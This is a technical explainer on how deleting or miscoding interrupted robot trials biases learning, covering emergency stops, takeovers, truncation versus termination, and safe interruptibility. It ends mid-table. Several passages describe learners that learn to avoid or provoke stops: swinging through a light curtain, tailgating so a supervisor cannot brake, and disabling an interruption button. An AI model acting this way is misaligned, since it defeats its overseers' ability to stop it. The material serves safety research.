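# Correcting selection bias from interrupted trials in robot learning datasets

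## Robot trials, their logs, and what an interruption removes

Many robots learn from records of earlier attempts at a task. Some attempts end early because a bystander presses the emergency stop, an operator takes the controls, or a safety device halts the machine. Some laboratories keep the records of these attempts, while others trim them or throw them away. If the missing attempts are mostly ones that were going badly, the remaining records make the robot's actions look safer than they are, and a learning algorithm trained on them can rank highest the actions that led to the interruptions. Statisticians call this distortion selection bias. They also see it in medical trials, where the patients who drop out are often the ones who fare worst, and several of the remedies in robotics derive from theirs.

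### A trial and its value

A trial, which many papers call an "episode", is one attempt at a task, such as a robot arm moving a mug from a table to a shelf. It runs from the starting position to whatever ends the attempt. Many times a second, the arm's computer reads the cameras and joint sensors. The situation at that moment is the state, $s$. The readings capture only part of it, since cameras can't measure how slippery the mug is. The computer then picks an action, $a$, such as a small movement of every joint, and logs a reward, $r$, a number the designers use to score how well things are going. A common choice is 1 when the mug stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The trial's log lists these entries in order, and one step of it (state, action, reward, next state) is called a transition.

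The rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state is its policy, $\pi$. To compare policies one needs a score for a whole stretch of behaviour. The usual score is the return, the sum of all rewards from time $t$ onward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a mug that reaches the shelf 50 steps from now adds 0.61 to the return, and one that takes 100 steps adds 0.37. Faster policies therefore score higher.

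Most of the argument about interrupted trials concerns one further quantity, the action value:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

This is the average return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. If swinging the mug straight across has a value of 0.3 and carrying it around the edge of the table has a value of 0.5, the better policy goes around. Action values satisfy a consistency rule, $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,r + \gamma Q^\pi(s',a')\,]$, where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action the policy chooses there. An algorithm can therefore update its estimate from a single transition, using its current estimate of the next action's value. At the true end of a task nothing comes next, so the algorithm uses $r$ alone. It therefore matters whether the last line of a log marks the end of the task or only the moment when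 somebody stopped the robot.

### Learning from logs

Imitation learning trains a robot to copy demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the algorithm adjusts the policy to give high probability to the actions that a demonstrator took in the recorded states. *LeRobot* (2026), the paper on an open-source robot learning library, presents cloning as the pragmatic alternative to reinforcement learning on real robots because it requires no reward design and reduces the robot's need to try risky actions.

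Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. That policy can in principle do better than any demonstrator, but unlike cloning, reinforcement learning needs records of failure to estimate how badly the bad actions turn out. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log, with no new trials. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, reviews the main offline methods and notes that none of them creates evidence about outcomes absent from the data.

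Learning algorithms also differ in whose behaviour produced their data. An on-policy algorithm learns from trials that the current policy has just run, and needs new ones after every few updates. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from trials run by older versions of the policy, other programs or people. It stores these trials in a replay buffer and reuses them. Real trials take time and wear out the robot, so Gao and colleagues consider off-policy learning often the better choice on hardware. However, if someone deletes a trial from the buffer, it will be missing from every later update.

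### Who or what ends a trial early

An interruption is any outside event that ends or overrides the robot's own behaviour during a trial. The simplest is the emergency stop, a button that halts the robot in situations nobody planned for. The log records that somebody wanted the robot to stop, but not what it should have done instead.

In a factory, the emergency stop button may only supplement other protections. The design in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) relies first on the layout of the workspace and a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when a person or the robot breaks one. After a stop from either the curtain or the button, a person must acknowledge it by hand before the robot may move again. The safe state for a humanoid is a balanced standstill, because it would fall over if the power were cut. The light curtain is an automatic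 monitor, a device or program that halts the robot without waiting for human judgement. Engineers use monitors because people get tired and react slowly.

In a takeover, a person controls the robot for a while and may then hand control back. Operators take over to prevent damage, to rescue the trial, or to record a correction the robot can learn from. *Cortex 2.0* (2026), a paper on robot arms in industrial use, lists three conditions that require a human during its evaluation: a collision, motion that repeats or oscillates without progress, and a scene that the policy can no longer repair, for example because objects are entangled. The human then intervenes only as much as the robot needs to continue from the last recoverable state. All three conditions occur when a trial has already gone wrong, so the interrupted trials in that evaluation are not a random sample.

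Time limits keep a stuck robot from occupying the bench, but they cut off slow trials, which are often the difficult ones. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark in which people take over from points where a robot policy failed, contains a small example. In one family of tasks, the collectors made two attempts at level 4 from the same starting situation, and both reached the 90-second limit. The collectors then stopped work on level 4 and never collected level 5.

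Hardware faults are the only interruptions that nobody chooses. A battery may run down, a network link may drop, or a joint may reach its limit and lock. Some of these faults depend heavily on what the robot was doing, while others are unrelated to it.

### Four levels of loss

The damage an interruption does to the data depends more on what people do with the log afterwards than on the stop itself. Suppose the arm tries 100 times to put the mug on the shelf. It succeeds in 60 attempts, fails without intervention in 25, and an operator stops it in the other 15.

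The mildest loss is a missing outcome. The log ends at the stop, so it is unknown whether the attempt would have succeeded. An analyst can still count all 15 stops and list the state and action before each, which is enough to find that, say, 12 came during the straight swing. The analyst also knows that between 60 and 75 of the 100 attempts would have succeeded if nobody had interfered.

The flag that ends a trial in a robot log can be misread. In *Rollout then Recycle*, Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) released 3,718 real-robot trials from low-cost arms, including 3,118 runs of learned policies, 2,288 of which failed. They set no time limit. They cut successful runs at the moment of completion and let failures run until the operator stopped them. Every trial ends with the same "done" flag, and the team warns that on a failure it marks the operator's stop, not a terminal state. An offline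 algorithm that treats the flag as terminal will assume that nothing could have followed, which is unfounded if the arm was still trying and might have succeeded.

A cut segment, where someone removes the seconds around the stop and keeps the rest of the trial, is worse. If the log marks the cut, one can still count 15 stops among 100 trials but cannot tell which action came before each stop, which is the information a learner needs. If the log does not mark the cut, the trial looks short and uneventful.

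People cut such segments because handing control from a policy to a human produces hesitation and jerks that they don't want a robot to imitate. Automatic cleaning can have a similar effect. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted 10,207.57 hours of robot recordings to a common format and marked 135.12 hours for exclusion, partly by checking for discontinuities in the motion. Emergency stops change the motion abruptly, so this check could plausibly catch some of them. Ye and colleagues masked the excluded frames rather than deleting them, which keeps the frames recoverable.

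When interrupted trials are deleted but still counted, the recordings are lost and only a tally remains. We still know that 100 attempts took place and that 15 ended in a stop, so the bound of 60 to 75 successes holds for the task as a whole. The 15 stops can no longer be split by state or action, so the tally can correct a success rate but not an action value. *FailPoint-X* keeps such a tally for its takeover attempts, with separate counts for discarded successes, operator stops and physics faults. It leaves physics faults out of the denominator of the human success rate, but a reader who disagrees can use the counts to put them back.

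At the last level, interrupted trials leave no trace. The dataset contains 85 trials, 60 of them successful, and nothing in it shows that the 71 percent success rate needs correcting. Trials can easily be lost this way. In LeRobot's recording tool, according to Hugging Face's *Cheat sheet*, the left arrow key deletes the current episode so that the operator can try again. This is a reasonable convenience for recording demonstrations, but an operator who doesn't count the key presses may be unable to say later how many attempts it took to save thirty episodes.

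### Selection bias, scarcity and changed conditions

Selection bias is error that arises when what happened, or what would have happened, affects whether something gets recorded. Emergency stops are an example of the second case. A good operator presses the button before the mug falls, so the fall that would explain the missing data never happens.

Collecting more trials does not correct this error, although it is easy to confuse with the effect of having too little data. If all 15 stopped attempts would have failed, the true success rate is 60 percent. The estimate from the 85 surviving trials is 71 percent, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A hundred times as many trials under the same deletion rule would reduce the standard error to half a point but leave the estimate at 71 percent, making people more confident in the wrong number.

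Selection bias from interrupted trials also differs from a change of conditions between training and use. A policy trained in a bright laboratory may fail in a dim warehouse even though every laboratory record was accurate. Gao and colleagues describe a related problem in behaviour cloning, where the robot's own small errors lead it into situations that no demonstrator visited. In both cases, the log accurately describes the conditions in which it was recorded. Selection bias makes the log inaccurate even for those conditions, with the same arm and the same mug on the same afternoon. The problems can occur together, and probably do when a robot trained under supervision is used without anyone at the stop button.

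### What current datasets keep

Ye and colleagues, writing in November 2026, find that most robot learning datasets are strongly biased toward successful expert demonstrations, and that failed and nearly failed trials are often thrown away or labelled only coarsely. RoboMIND, for example, has 107,000 trajectories recorded under human control and 5,000 real-world failures with annotated causes, according to Gao and colleagues. It is probably better than most datasets in this respect, since it includes failures at all. Real-world benchmarks routinely produce failures, but Selvaraj and colleagues compared eight of them and found that none released its runs as a labelled collection.

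Whether a dataset full of successes is biased depends on how it is used. Fifty good folds are suitable for showing a robot how to fold a towel, but using them to estimate how actions turn out introduces bias. Gao and colleagues similarly argue that quality standards depend on the training objective, so a failed trial may be useless for cloning but valuable for learning a reward.

They also distinguish failed behaviour from broken records, and any rule for deleting trials has to respect that distinction. A trial can be unsuccessful because the robot dropped a cup, which is information about its behaviour, or because a camera froze, which leaves a broken record. They advise checking that a record is intact before labelling its outcome, and preserving three labels: whether the record is intact, how the task ended, and who was in control. A different survey with the same short title, *Physical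 AI* (2026), recommends failure records that separate timeouts, safety aborts and external disturbances, on the grounds that the way people collect data is part of the mechanism that generates it.

Deleting trials with camera failures can bias a dataset if the failures depend on how the robot was moving. If cameras freeze at random, deleting those trials only makes the dataset smaller. But if a camera cable tends to work loose when the arm swings fast, deleting the "corrupted" records removes a disproportionate share of fast swings, even though everyone followed the rules.

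*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes the largest recent example, in which 96 two-armed robots practised packing phones into boxes for most of a day while operators labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The timeline of the run contains 9,834 episodes, each marked as a success, failure or system error. The researchers also logged 30 fault incidents on 22 of the robots. Nineteen began with a computing or network problem, nine with hardware, and two with a robot that was not ready. The fleet lost 8.3 of about 660 robot-hours to these incidents, or 1.3 percent.

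When a fault occurred, the system discarded the unfinished episode, because each robot stored its current episode locally and sent it to the training servers only once it was complete and labelled. In the terms above, this looks like a deleted trial with a surviving tally. The harm is probably small. If every incident destroyed one episode, the loss would be 30 episodes against nearly ten thousand, and whether a server runs out of memory does not depend on how the robot holds a phone. A few incidents may have introduced bias, however. The researchers list a triggered joint limit among the typical faults, and whether a joint reaches its limit depends on where the policy sent the arm. Operators also monitored safety during the run, and the three marks do not separately identify trials that an operator stopped.

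The learning method filtered the data far more than the faults did. Successful trials went into the buffer that supplied actions to imitate, while failed trials served only as temporary search queries. The system took up to three seconds from shortly before the end of a failed trial, looked for similar moments in successful trials, and trained more often on those. This was deliberate and worked well for imitation. On phone packing, the final policy succeeded in 98.3 percent of 120 test trials on robots that had contributed no training data.

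In an earlier stage of the same project, before the robots practised alone, human operators watched them on five tasks and took over when something went wrong. The project stored 2,330 trials from this stage, all successful. It kept each one in full, with a flag on every frame for who was in control, and in training it skipped the first moments after each takeover. The policies that entered this stage had succeeded in only 36.3 percent of their test trials on average, so the operators must have rescued many attempts. Some attempts presumably failed anyway, but the stored trials don't show how many, which makes this stage harder to assess than the later one.

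## Which value the learner should estimate: with interruptions or without

A success rate is biased only relative to the quantity someone wants to know, so the choice of target has to come before any correction. For example, when an operator takes over from a robot arm and puts the mug on the shelf by hand, the trial ends in success. That success should not count in the arm's favour if the arm will run alone, but it probably should if an operator will always be next to it.

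### Four targets

In the earlier example, 100 attempts produced 60 successes, 25 failures and 15 interruptions. Suppose the interruptions were takeovers, the operator finished 12 of the 15 by hand, and 5 of the 15 would have succeeded if the operator had done nothing.

The uninterrupted value is the expected total reward of a policy if nobody ever interrupted it. With a reward of 1 per mug on the shelf and no discounting, it is 0.65 here. The supervised value is the expected total reward of the robot and its supervisor together, with the supervisor intervening as before, and it is 0.72. Counting every interruption as a failure gives 0.60. The fourth target, the return up to the stop, leaves out whatever happened after the operator stepped in. It is also 0.60 here because the arm earns nothing until the mug is on the shelf, but the last two targets would differ for a robot that earns reward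 along the way. If a robot sorts 40 parcels before somebody stops it, its return up to the stop is 40, but an analyst who counts the stop as a failure may score the whole shift as zero.

A complete log is enough to compute three of these four numbers. Computing the fourth, the uninterrupted value, also requires knowing that 5 of the interrupted attempts would have succeeded, which no log records.

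Clinical trials raise the same question when patients quit a drug or need a second one. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline for drug regulators also known as E9(R1), calls these intercurrent events and describes several strategies for handling them. Under a hypothetical strategy, the analyst estimates what would have happened without the event, which corresponds to the uninterrupted value. Under a treatment policy strategy, the analyst uses the final outcome regardless of the event, which corresponds to the supervised value. A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome, for example by counting a patient who quits because of toxicity as a treatment failure. A while-on-treatment strategy uses only measurements taken before the event. The guideline also separates intercurrent events from missing data. In robot datasets, a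 takeover is likewise an event that the target has to account for, whereas a deleted recording of the takeover is missing data.

The learner should estimate the value without interruptions if the robot will later work without its supervisor, or if people stopped it for reasons that will not recur, such as visitors in the laboratory. ICH asks analysts to spell out the imagined scenario, because "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. Similarly, "if nobody had stopped the arm" could mean that no operator was present or that nothing happened to alarm the operator. The second reading describes easier trials than a buyer who runs the arm alone will get.

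The value with interruptions is more useful if the supervisor will stay in place after training. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots with a recovery controller that took over whenever the robot left a designated safe region. They distinguish the return of the policy alone from the return of policy and controller together, and point out that training shows only the combined return. They optimise the combined return because they expect the controller to remain active in use. They also prove a bound on the gap between the two returns, which shrinks as the safe region grows. However, the bound depends on how often the policy alone would leave the region, which training cannot show because the controller always steps in.

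Counting stops as failures makes sense where the stop is the harm, such as on a production line that halts with the robot. The return up to the stop is useful for narrower questions, such as how many parcels per minute the robot sorts while it is in control. It can mislead if each step carries a penalty, because a policy that alarms the operator into stopping it after five seconds accumulates little penalty. For the clinical equivalent, ICH recommends also reporting the time until the event.

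### The warehouse robot

ICH wants the question to determine the data collection and analysis, but in reinforcement learning the update rule often determines the target before anyone has thought about it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrated this with a robot that can stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6 per job, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. The outdoor reward is larger because the owner cares more about those boxes. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore averages 0.5, and a robot that learns from these rewards will choose sorting.

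The estimate of 0.5 is correct as a supervised value but wrong as an uninterrupted value. If the owner later buys a rain cover and the shutdowns end, a robot that still stays inside loses 0.4 per job.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learner that ends up acting as if no interruption would ever happen again, even after many of them. They call this property safe interruptibility. Their first step was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy, and not as an event in its surroundings. An interruption scheme has three parts. A function $I(s)$ gives the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption, for instance because somebody has pressed the button. An interruption policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ then chooses the actions, perhaps to back away from a ledge or to stand still. A number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 limits how often the robot obeys. The robot therefore takes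 action $a$ with probability

$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

The limit means that the robot sometimes ignores the button, which is odd for a safety device. It exists because the learner must keep trying every action in every state. If the operator stopped the robot at the loading door every time, the robot would never learn the reward for carrying a box through it. $\theta$ may rise toward 1 over time, but only slowly. One schedule that meets the proofs' conditions is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$. With $c = 1$ and natural logarithms, the robot would still ignore about 7 percent of button presses after a million time steps. A smaller $c$ reduces that share but leaves the learner with less uninterrupted experience.

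Nobody would accept such an emergency stop on a real arm, so the theorems describe an idealised case. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) uses similar schedules and notes that they guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. $\theta$ could rise faster if the operator tried to interrupt less often.

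### Why Q-learning and Sarsa disagree

Whether a learner is safely interruptible depends on its update rule. Orseau and Armstrong compared two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. After each transition, both move the estimate $Q(s,a)$ a little toward a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, whatever the robot did there, while Sarsa uses the action the robot took, even if an interruption forced it.

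A small example with two states and $\gamma = 0.5$ shows the consequence. In the first state, action $b$ earns 0.9 and keeps the robot there. Action $a$ earns 1 and leads to the second state, where $a$ earns 1 again. Interruptions happen only in the second state, where they force the robot to take $b$ for a reward of 0.

Without interruptions, always choosing $a$ is worth $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$, and staying in the first state with $b$ is worth $0.9 / (1 - 0.5) = 1.8$. If an interruption occurs on half the visits to the second state, the average reward there drops to 0.5. Even if no further interruption followed, $a$ would be worth only $1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75$, so $b$ is the better choice.

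Sarsa estimates the supervised value and therefore settles on $b$. It then rarely enters the second state, so the operator has little to interrupt. If the operator leaves, the robot will keep choosing a policy worth 1.8 when one worth 2 is available, even though the lack of interruptions might make it look well behaved.

Q-learning recovers the value of 2 from the same kind of experience. When an interruption forces $b$ in the second state, the poor result lowers only the estimate for $b$ in that state. The estimate for $a$ in the first state depends on the best action in the second state, which is still $a$, worth 2. In the limit, the first state's estimates are 2 for $a$ and 1.9 for $b$ (an immediate reward of 0.9 plus half of 2).

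Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change. Their variant, Safe-Sarsa, computes the target using a next action freshly sampled from the robot's own policy, rather than the action that an interruption may have forced. The estimates then converge to the same values as without interruptions.

These proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a separate table entry for every state and action, whereas real robots have continuous states and use neural networks. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether algorithms that adjust the policy directly can be repaired as easily. Daneshmand and colleagues use such an algorithm and correct it by leaving the recovery controller's actions out of the policy update. This correction is unbiased only for the supervised value.

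Q-learning is indifferent to interruptions only if they override actions and leave the surroundings unchanged. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which a simulated robot must pass through a corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points. Half the time, a cell in the corridor freezes the robot until the trial ends, with a penalty of 1 point per step. The robot can take a longer route to step on a button that disables the freezing, and the policy with the highest expected reward does so. Q-learning does not prevent this, because no action would have moved the robot out of the frozen cell, so the learner treats freezing as part of how the cell works.

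### A true end or a cut

The log often ends at an emergency stop, so there is no next action and the programmer has to decide what the update should use in place of future rewards. If the stop is a true end of the episode, the target for the last transition is $r$. If the stop only cuts the episode short, the target is $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the learner's estimate of what the robot would still have earned from $s'$, the state where the log ends. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping.

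The difference can be large, and its direction depends on the reward scheme. With $\gamma = 0.99$:

| Reward scheme | Target if the stop is a cut | Target if the stop is a true end |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step until the mug is on the shelf, 50 steps of work left | −39.5 | −1 |
| +1 per step for a walking robot that would stay upright indefinitely | 100 | 1 |
| 1 when the mug reaches the shelf, 50 steps from now | 0.61 | 0 |

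In the first scheme, treating a stop as a true end makes stops attractive. The designers penalized every step so that the arm would hurry, but the easiest way to avoid the remaining penalties is to provoke a stop, perhaps by swinging through the light curtain. In the second scheme, the walking robot loses 99 points at a stop, a penalty that nobody wrote into the reward, so it will learn to avoid stops by nearly any means. Leike and colleagues make the same point about shutdown in general. If shutdown sets the return to zero, a learner gains by either seeking or preventing it, unless the expected future reward is exactly zero.

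Researchers first worked this out for time limits. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two cases. If the task lasts a fixed time, the limit is a true end, and the learner needs the remaining time as an input. If the limit only serves to restart training from varied situations, it is a cut, which stops the episode but not the task. With cuts coded as cuts rather than true ends, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. The team extended the rule to any early end that the environment did not cause, which covers most emergency stops.

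They also reran an experiment in which larger replay buffers had badly slowed learning. Once they coded time limits as cuts, buffer size made almost no difference. They attribute the earlier slowdown to the pattern of time-outs changing as the policy changes. Old transitions with a false "end" mark therefore reflect the behavior of an earlier policy, and a large buffer keeps them longer.

The distinction is now standard in software. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a common interface between learning programs and simulated tasks. Since version 0.26, the interface has reported termination and truncation separately. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* says it is incorrect to use the older formula, which sets future value to zero whenever an episode is "done". *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for graphics processors, follows the same rule.

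Robot logs are less tidy. Selvaraj and colleagues' recordings, for example, use a single "done" flag for every kind of ending. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes how a policy looks worse than it is when people end slow trials by hand and the analysis assumes that those trials would never have reached the goal.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, directly tested the coding of emergency stops in a simulated moon lander. They fine-tuned an existing policy with a method that favours staying close to it, and set the additional reward to zero, so the policy should not have changed. When stops were coded as true ends, however, the policy learned to avoid them and its success rate collapsed. They recommend coding stops as cuts and adding an explicit penalty of 1 for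 each.

An explicit penalty at least has a known size, but it still changes the target. Suppose the warehouse robot has correctly learned that outdoor work is worth 1, and the designers then subtract $c$ from its reward for each shutdown. Outdoor work is now worth $1 - c/2$, which falls below 0.6 once $c$ exceeds 0.8, so a penalty of 1 would send the robot back inside. That is the right outcome if a shutdown really is as bad as a carried box is good, but otherwise it recreates the original problem. The penalty also cannot replace a reward for the task. Pronovost and colleagues found that when avoiding stops was the only objective, the lander learned to stay away from the ground instead of landing.

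### When the trial resumes

After many interruptions the robot resumes following a delay, so the interruption is neither a true end nor a simple cut. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, studied a model car that learns to race. After a collision, a fixed controller steers the car away from the wall and hands control back. Coding the collision as a true end discards all later reward, which Honda and colleagues call a hidden collision penalty. Coding it as an ordinary cut, and continuing from the state after recovery as if one step had passed, ignores the time recovery takes. They instead multiply the value after recovery by $\gamma^{L}$, where $L$ is the number of steps until the car drives itself again. Recovery took 38 steps on average in one of their simulations. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this keeps about 68 percent of the value after recovery, compared with none under a true end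 and 99 percent under an ordinary cut.

This is a supervised value, with the recovery controller as the supervisor. In the final tests, however, each run ended at the first collision, because Honda and colleagues regard any collision during deployment as a failure. On three simulated tracks, cars trained with the ordinary cut drove too aggressively and crashed in every test run. Cars trained with a true end crashed in 70 to 87 percent of runs, and cars trained with ReBound crashed in 3 to 33 percent.

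ReBound's gains do not come from the better target alone. ReBound also subtracts a running average from every reward to stabilise learning, and without that step it earned less reward than the true-end version on all three tracks. Results were mixed with a different base algorithm. On the physical car, ReBound averaged 2.0 metres per second against 1.4 for the true-end version, but each figure comes from a single training run.

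*Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) adds a more general reason not to treat the handover between two alternating policies as a true end. Doing so makes the learner's value estimate for the task policy depend on how the reset policy behaves.

Even when an interruption is correctly coded as a cut, the learner still has to estimate $V(s')$. After a time limit this is usually feasible, because other trials pass through similar states and continue. But if an operator stops every fast swing at the same point, no trial continues from there. The learner then has to extrapolate from calmer situations, and its estimate is probably too optimistic. If the operator presses the button after the mug has shattered, however, the task is already over, and the stop is correctly coded as a true end.

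### Danger and the supervisor's habits

A robot that learns as if nobody had ever stopped it seems to ignore a warning, since operators press the button for a reason. Perhaps the person in the warehouse carries the robot inside because rain ruins its electronics. If so, the robot should not still prefer outdoor work after training.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already chosen a correct reward function. If rain destroys electronics, a reward of 1 for outdoor work with no penalty for water damage isn't correct. Suppose a trip in the rain earns nothing and causes damage worth 5. Outdoor work without shutdowns then averages −2, so a robot that follows the uninterrupted value would stay inside. El Mhamdi and colleagues state more generally that the learner should learn the dynamics of its environment but not the pattern of interruptions.

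The value with interruptions and the value without them differ whenever supervisors differ. One operator may stop the arm 30 centimetres from the edge of the table and another at 10 centimetres. A robot that treats stops as bad outcomes will learn a different boundary from each operator, even though the table edge is in the same place.

A learner can also exploit a supervisor's habits. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car gets more reward for arriving sooner, so it learns to prevent these interruptions by following too closely, despite a small penalty for doing so. When Adam later needs to brake because of snow, he can no longer do so safely.

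The reply is convincing about which value to estimate, but it doesn't provide the data needed to estimate it. To learn that rain ruins electronics, the robot needs some record of rain damage, which a good supervisor prevents. If the data contain only dry trips and shutdowns, a learner that ignores the shutdowns will conclude that outdoor work earns 1 in any weather. The robot would be safer with the supervised value of 0.5, even though that number partly reflects the supervisor's behaviour. A stop may be the only sign of danger in the log, so it is worth keeping as a separate label, with the operator's reason if there is one. An analyst can then use it to estimate the risk of harm without assuming that every stop was a failure.

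## When deleting interrupted trials biases learning

Deleting every interrupted trial, which seems to be the simplest way to estimate an uninterrupted value, usually leaves an unfair sample of what the robot does alone, even though each remaining trial ran without interference. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias, and they point to a small example in which deletion reverses a learner's choice between two actions.

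### A deletion that reverses the choice

A robot starts each trial in state $s_0$ and picks action $a$ or $b$. Action $b$ leads to a reward of 1/2 one step later. Action $a$ leads to $s_1$. Whatever the robot does next, it moves by chance to either $s_3$, for a reward of 0, or $s_4$, for a reward of 2/3. In the mug task, $b$ could be the careful path around the table, $a$ the straight swing, and $s_3$ the state where the mug has slipped in the gripper.

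The example's values without interruptions are $Q(s_0,b) = \gamma/2$ and $Q(s_0,a) = \gamma/3$. An even chance of $s_3$ and $s_4$ reproduces them, and the calculations below use that reconstruction:

$$Q(s_0,a) = \gamma\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\right) = \frac{\gamma}{3}$$

The robot should therefore choose $b$. Now suppose an operator presses the emergency stop whenever the robot enters $s_3$, and whoever maintains the dataset deletes those trials. In the remaining data, $s_1$ always leads to $s_4$. The learner estimates the value of $s_1$ at 2/3 and $Q(s_0,a)$ at $2\gamma/3$. Because this is greater than $\gamma/2$, it switches to $a$.

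The switch makes interruptions more frequent. A robot that tries both actions equally often enters $s_3$ in a quarter of its trials, but one that always swings enters it in half of them. Its true average reward is now 1/3, although 1/2 was available. The surviving trials average 2/3, so a team that judges progress by them would think the robot had improved.

An operator who sometimes looks away leaves some of the bad trials in. Let $d$ be the fraction of visits to $s_3$ that end in deletion. Out of 100 swings, the dataset keeps all 50 that reached $s_4$ and $50(1-d)$ of those that reached $s_3$, so the estimated value of $s_1$ is

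$$\frac{50\cdot\frac{2}{3}}{50 + 50(1-d)} = \frac{2/3}{2-d}.$$

The learner prefers $a$ once this estimate exceeds 1/2, when $2-d < 4/3$, or $d > 2/3$. Below that point the estimate is still too high (0.44 instead of 0.33 at $d = 1/2$), but the robot still makes the right choice. How much deletion a learner can tolerate depends on how close the alternatives are in value. If the careful path were worth 0.4 instead of 0.5, the choice would flip once deletion removed more than a third of the visits.

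Q-learning does not correct this bias, although it can cope with forced actions. Deleting the trials distorts how often $s_1$ leads to $s_3$ in the data, and no assumption about the robot's next action changes that. Reweighting trials by how likely the target policy was to take the recorded actions does not restore the missing visits either. Armstrong proves in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* that such reweighting can fail to converge when the robot's behaviour changes between trials.

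### When a learner can safely discard a step

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that discarding interrupted steps does no harm under one condition. Let $\Theta = 1$ if an interruption occurs during a step and $\Theta = 0$ otherwise. For a step that starts in state $s$ with action $a$ and produces reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the condition is

$$P(\Theta \mid s, a, s', r) = P(\Theta \mid s, a).$$

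In other words, given the state and the action, the outcome of the step provides no further information about whether an interruption occurred.

In their model, this condition holds by construction because the robot reads the stop button before it acts, and an interruption changes only which action it chooses. A real operator can also meet the condition, for example by stopping the arm whenever a visitor walks in, as long as visitors don't affect the mug.

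The result that follows is the pruning lemma. It states that, after the learner discards every interrupted step, the remaining steps show the same outcome probabilities as a robot that nobody interrupts. For a single robot the proof is one application of Bayes' rule:

$$P(s', r \mid s, a, \Theta = 0) = \frac{P(\Theta = 0 \mid s, a, s', r)\,P(s', r \mid s, a)}{P(\Theta = 0 \mid s, a)} = P(s', r \mid s, a)$$

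The condition makes the first factor in the numerator equal the denominator, so they cancel. The denominator must be greater than zero, so the operator has to let the robot act sometimes.

El Mhamdi and colleagues needed the lemma for groups of robots that each see only their own actions. For example, two arms might earn a reward of 1 when they make the same move, 0 or 1, and nothing otherwise. An operator keeps forcing the first arm into move 0 and the second into move 1. The second arm already prefers move 1 and tries a random move in 10 percent of steps. Without interruptions, move 0 would earn the first arm a reward 5 percent of the time. If the operator overrides the second arm nine times out of ten, that falls to 0.5 percent, and the first arm cannot tell that its partner's behaviour was forced. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose sending every arm a signal when any of them is interrupted,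 so that all of them can discard the step.

The lemma covers only interruptions that meet the condition, and El Mhamdi and colleagues describe what goes wrong when they don't. Suppose interruptions occur only in one state, $y_0$, and the learner discards observations that end there. The remaining data then underrepresent $y_0$ and overrepresent every other outcome. If the learner discards all such observations, $y_0$ looks unreachable. Removing different proportions of observations for different outcomes of the same state and action is enough to cause bias.

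The way people remove steps can also introduce errors. El Mhamdi and colleagues treat each step as a separate record that includes its own next state, so a gap in the sequence does no damage. But if somebody cuts the interrupted seconds out of a recording and joins the ends, the log will contain a transition that never happened, perhaps from a slipping mug to one held firmly in the gripper. A learning algorithm would then attribute the operator's recovery to the robot.

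### Steps, segments and whole trials

The same operator can meet the condition under one deletion rule and break it under another. Suppose that in the mug example the operator takes control on seeing $s_3$, whatever would have come next. The condition then holds for the steps that start in $s_3$. Discarding them leaves the earlier step from $s_1$ to $s_3$ in the log with its reward of 0. Anything larger removes that step as well. For 100 swings, half of which reach $s_3$:

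| What someone deletes | Steps from $s_1$ to $s_3$ left | Steps from $s_1$ to $s_4$ left | Estimated value of $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 1/3 |
| The steps after the takeover | 50 | 50 | 1/3 |
| Those steps and the one before | 0 | 50 | 2/3 |
| The whole trial | 0 | 50 | 2/3 |

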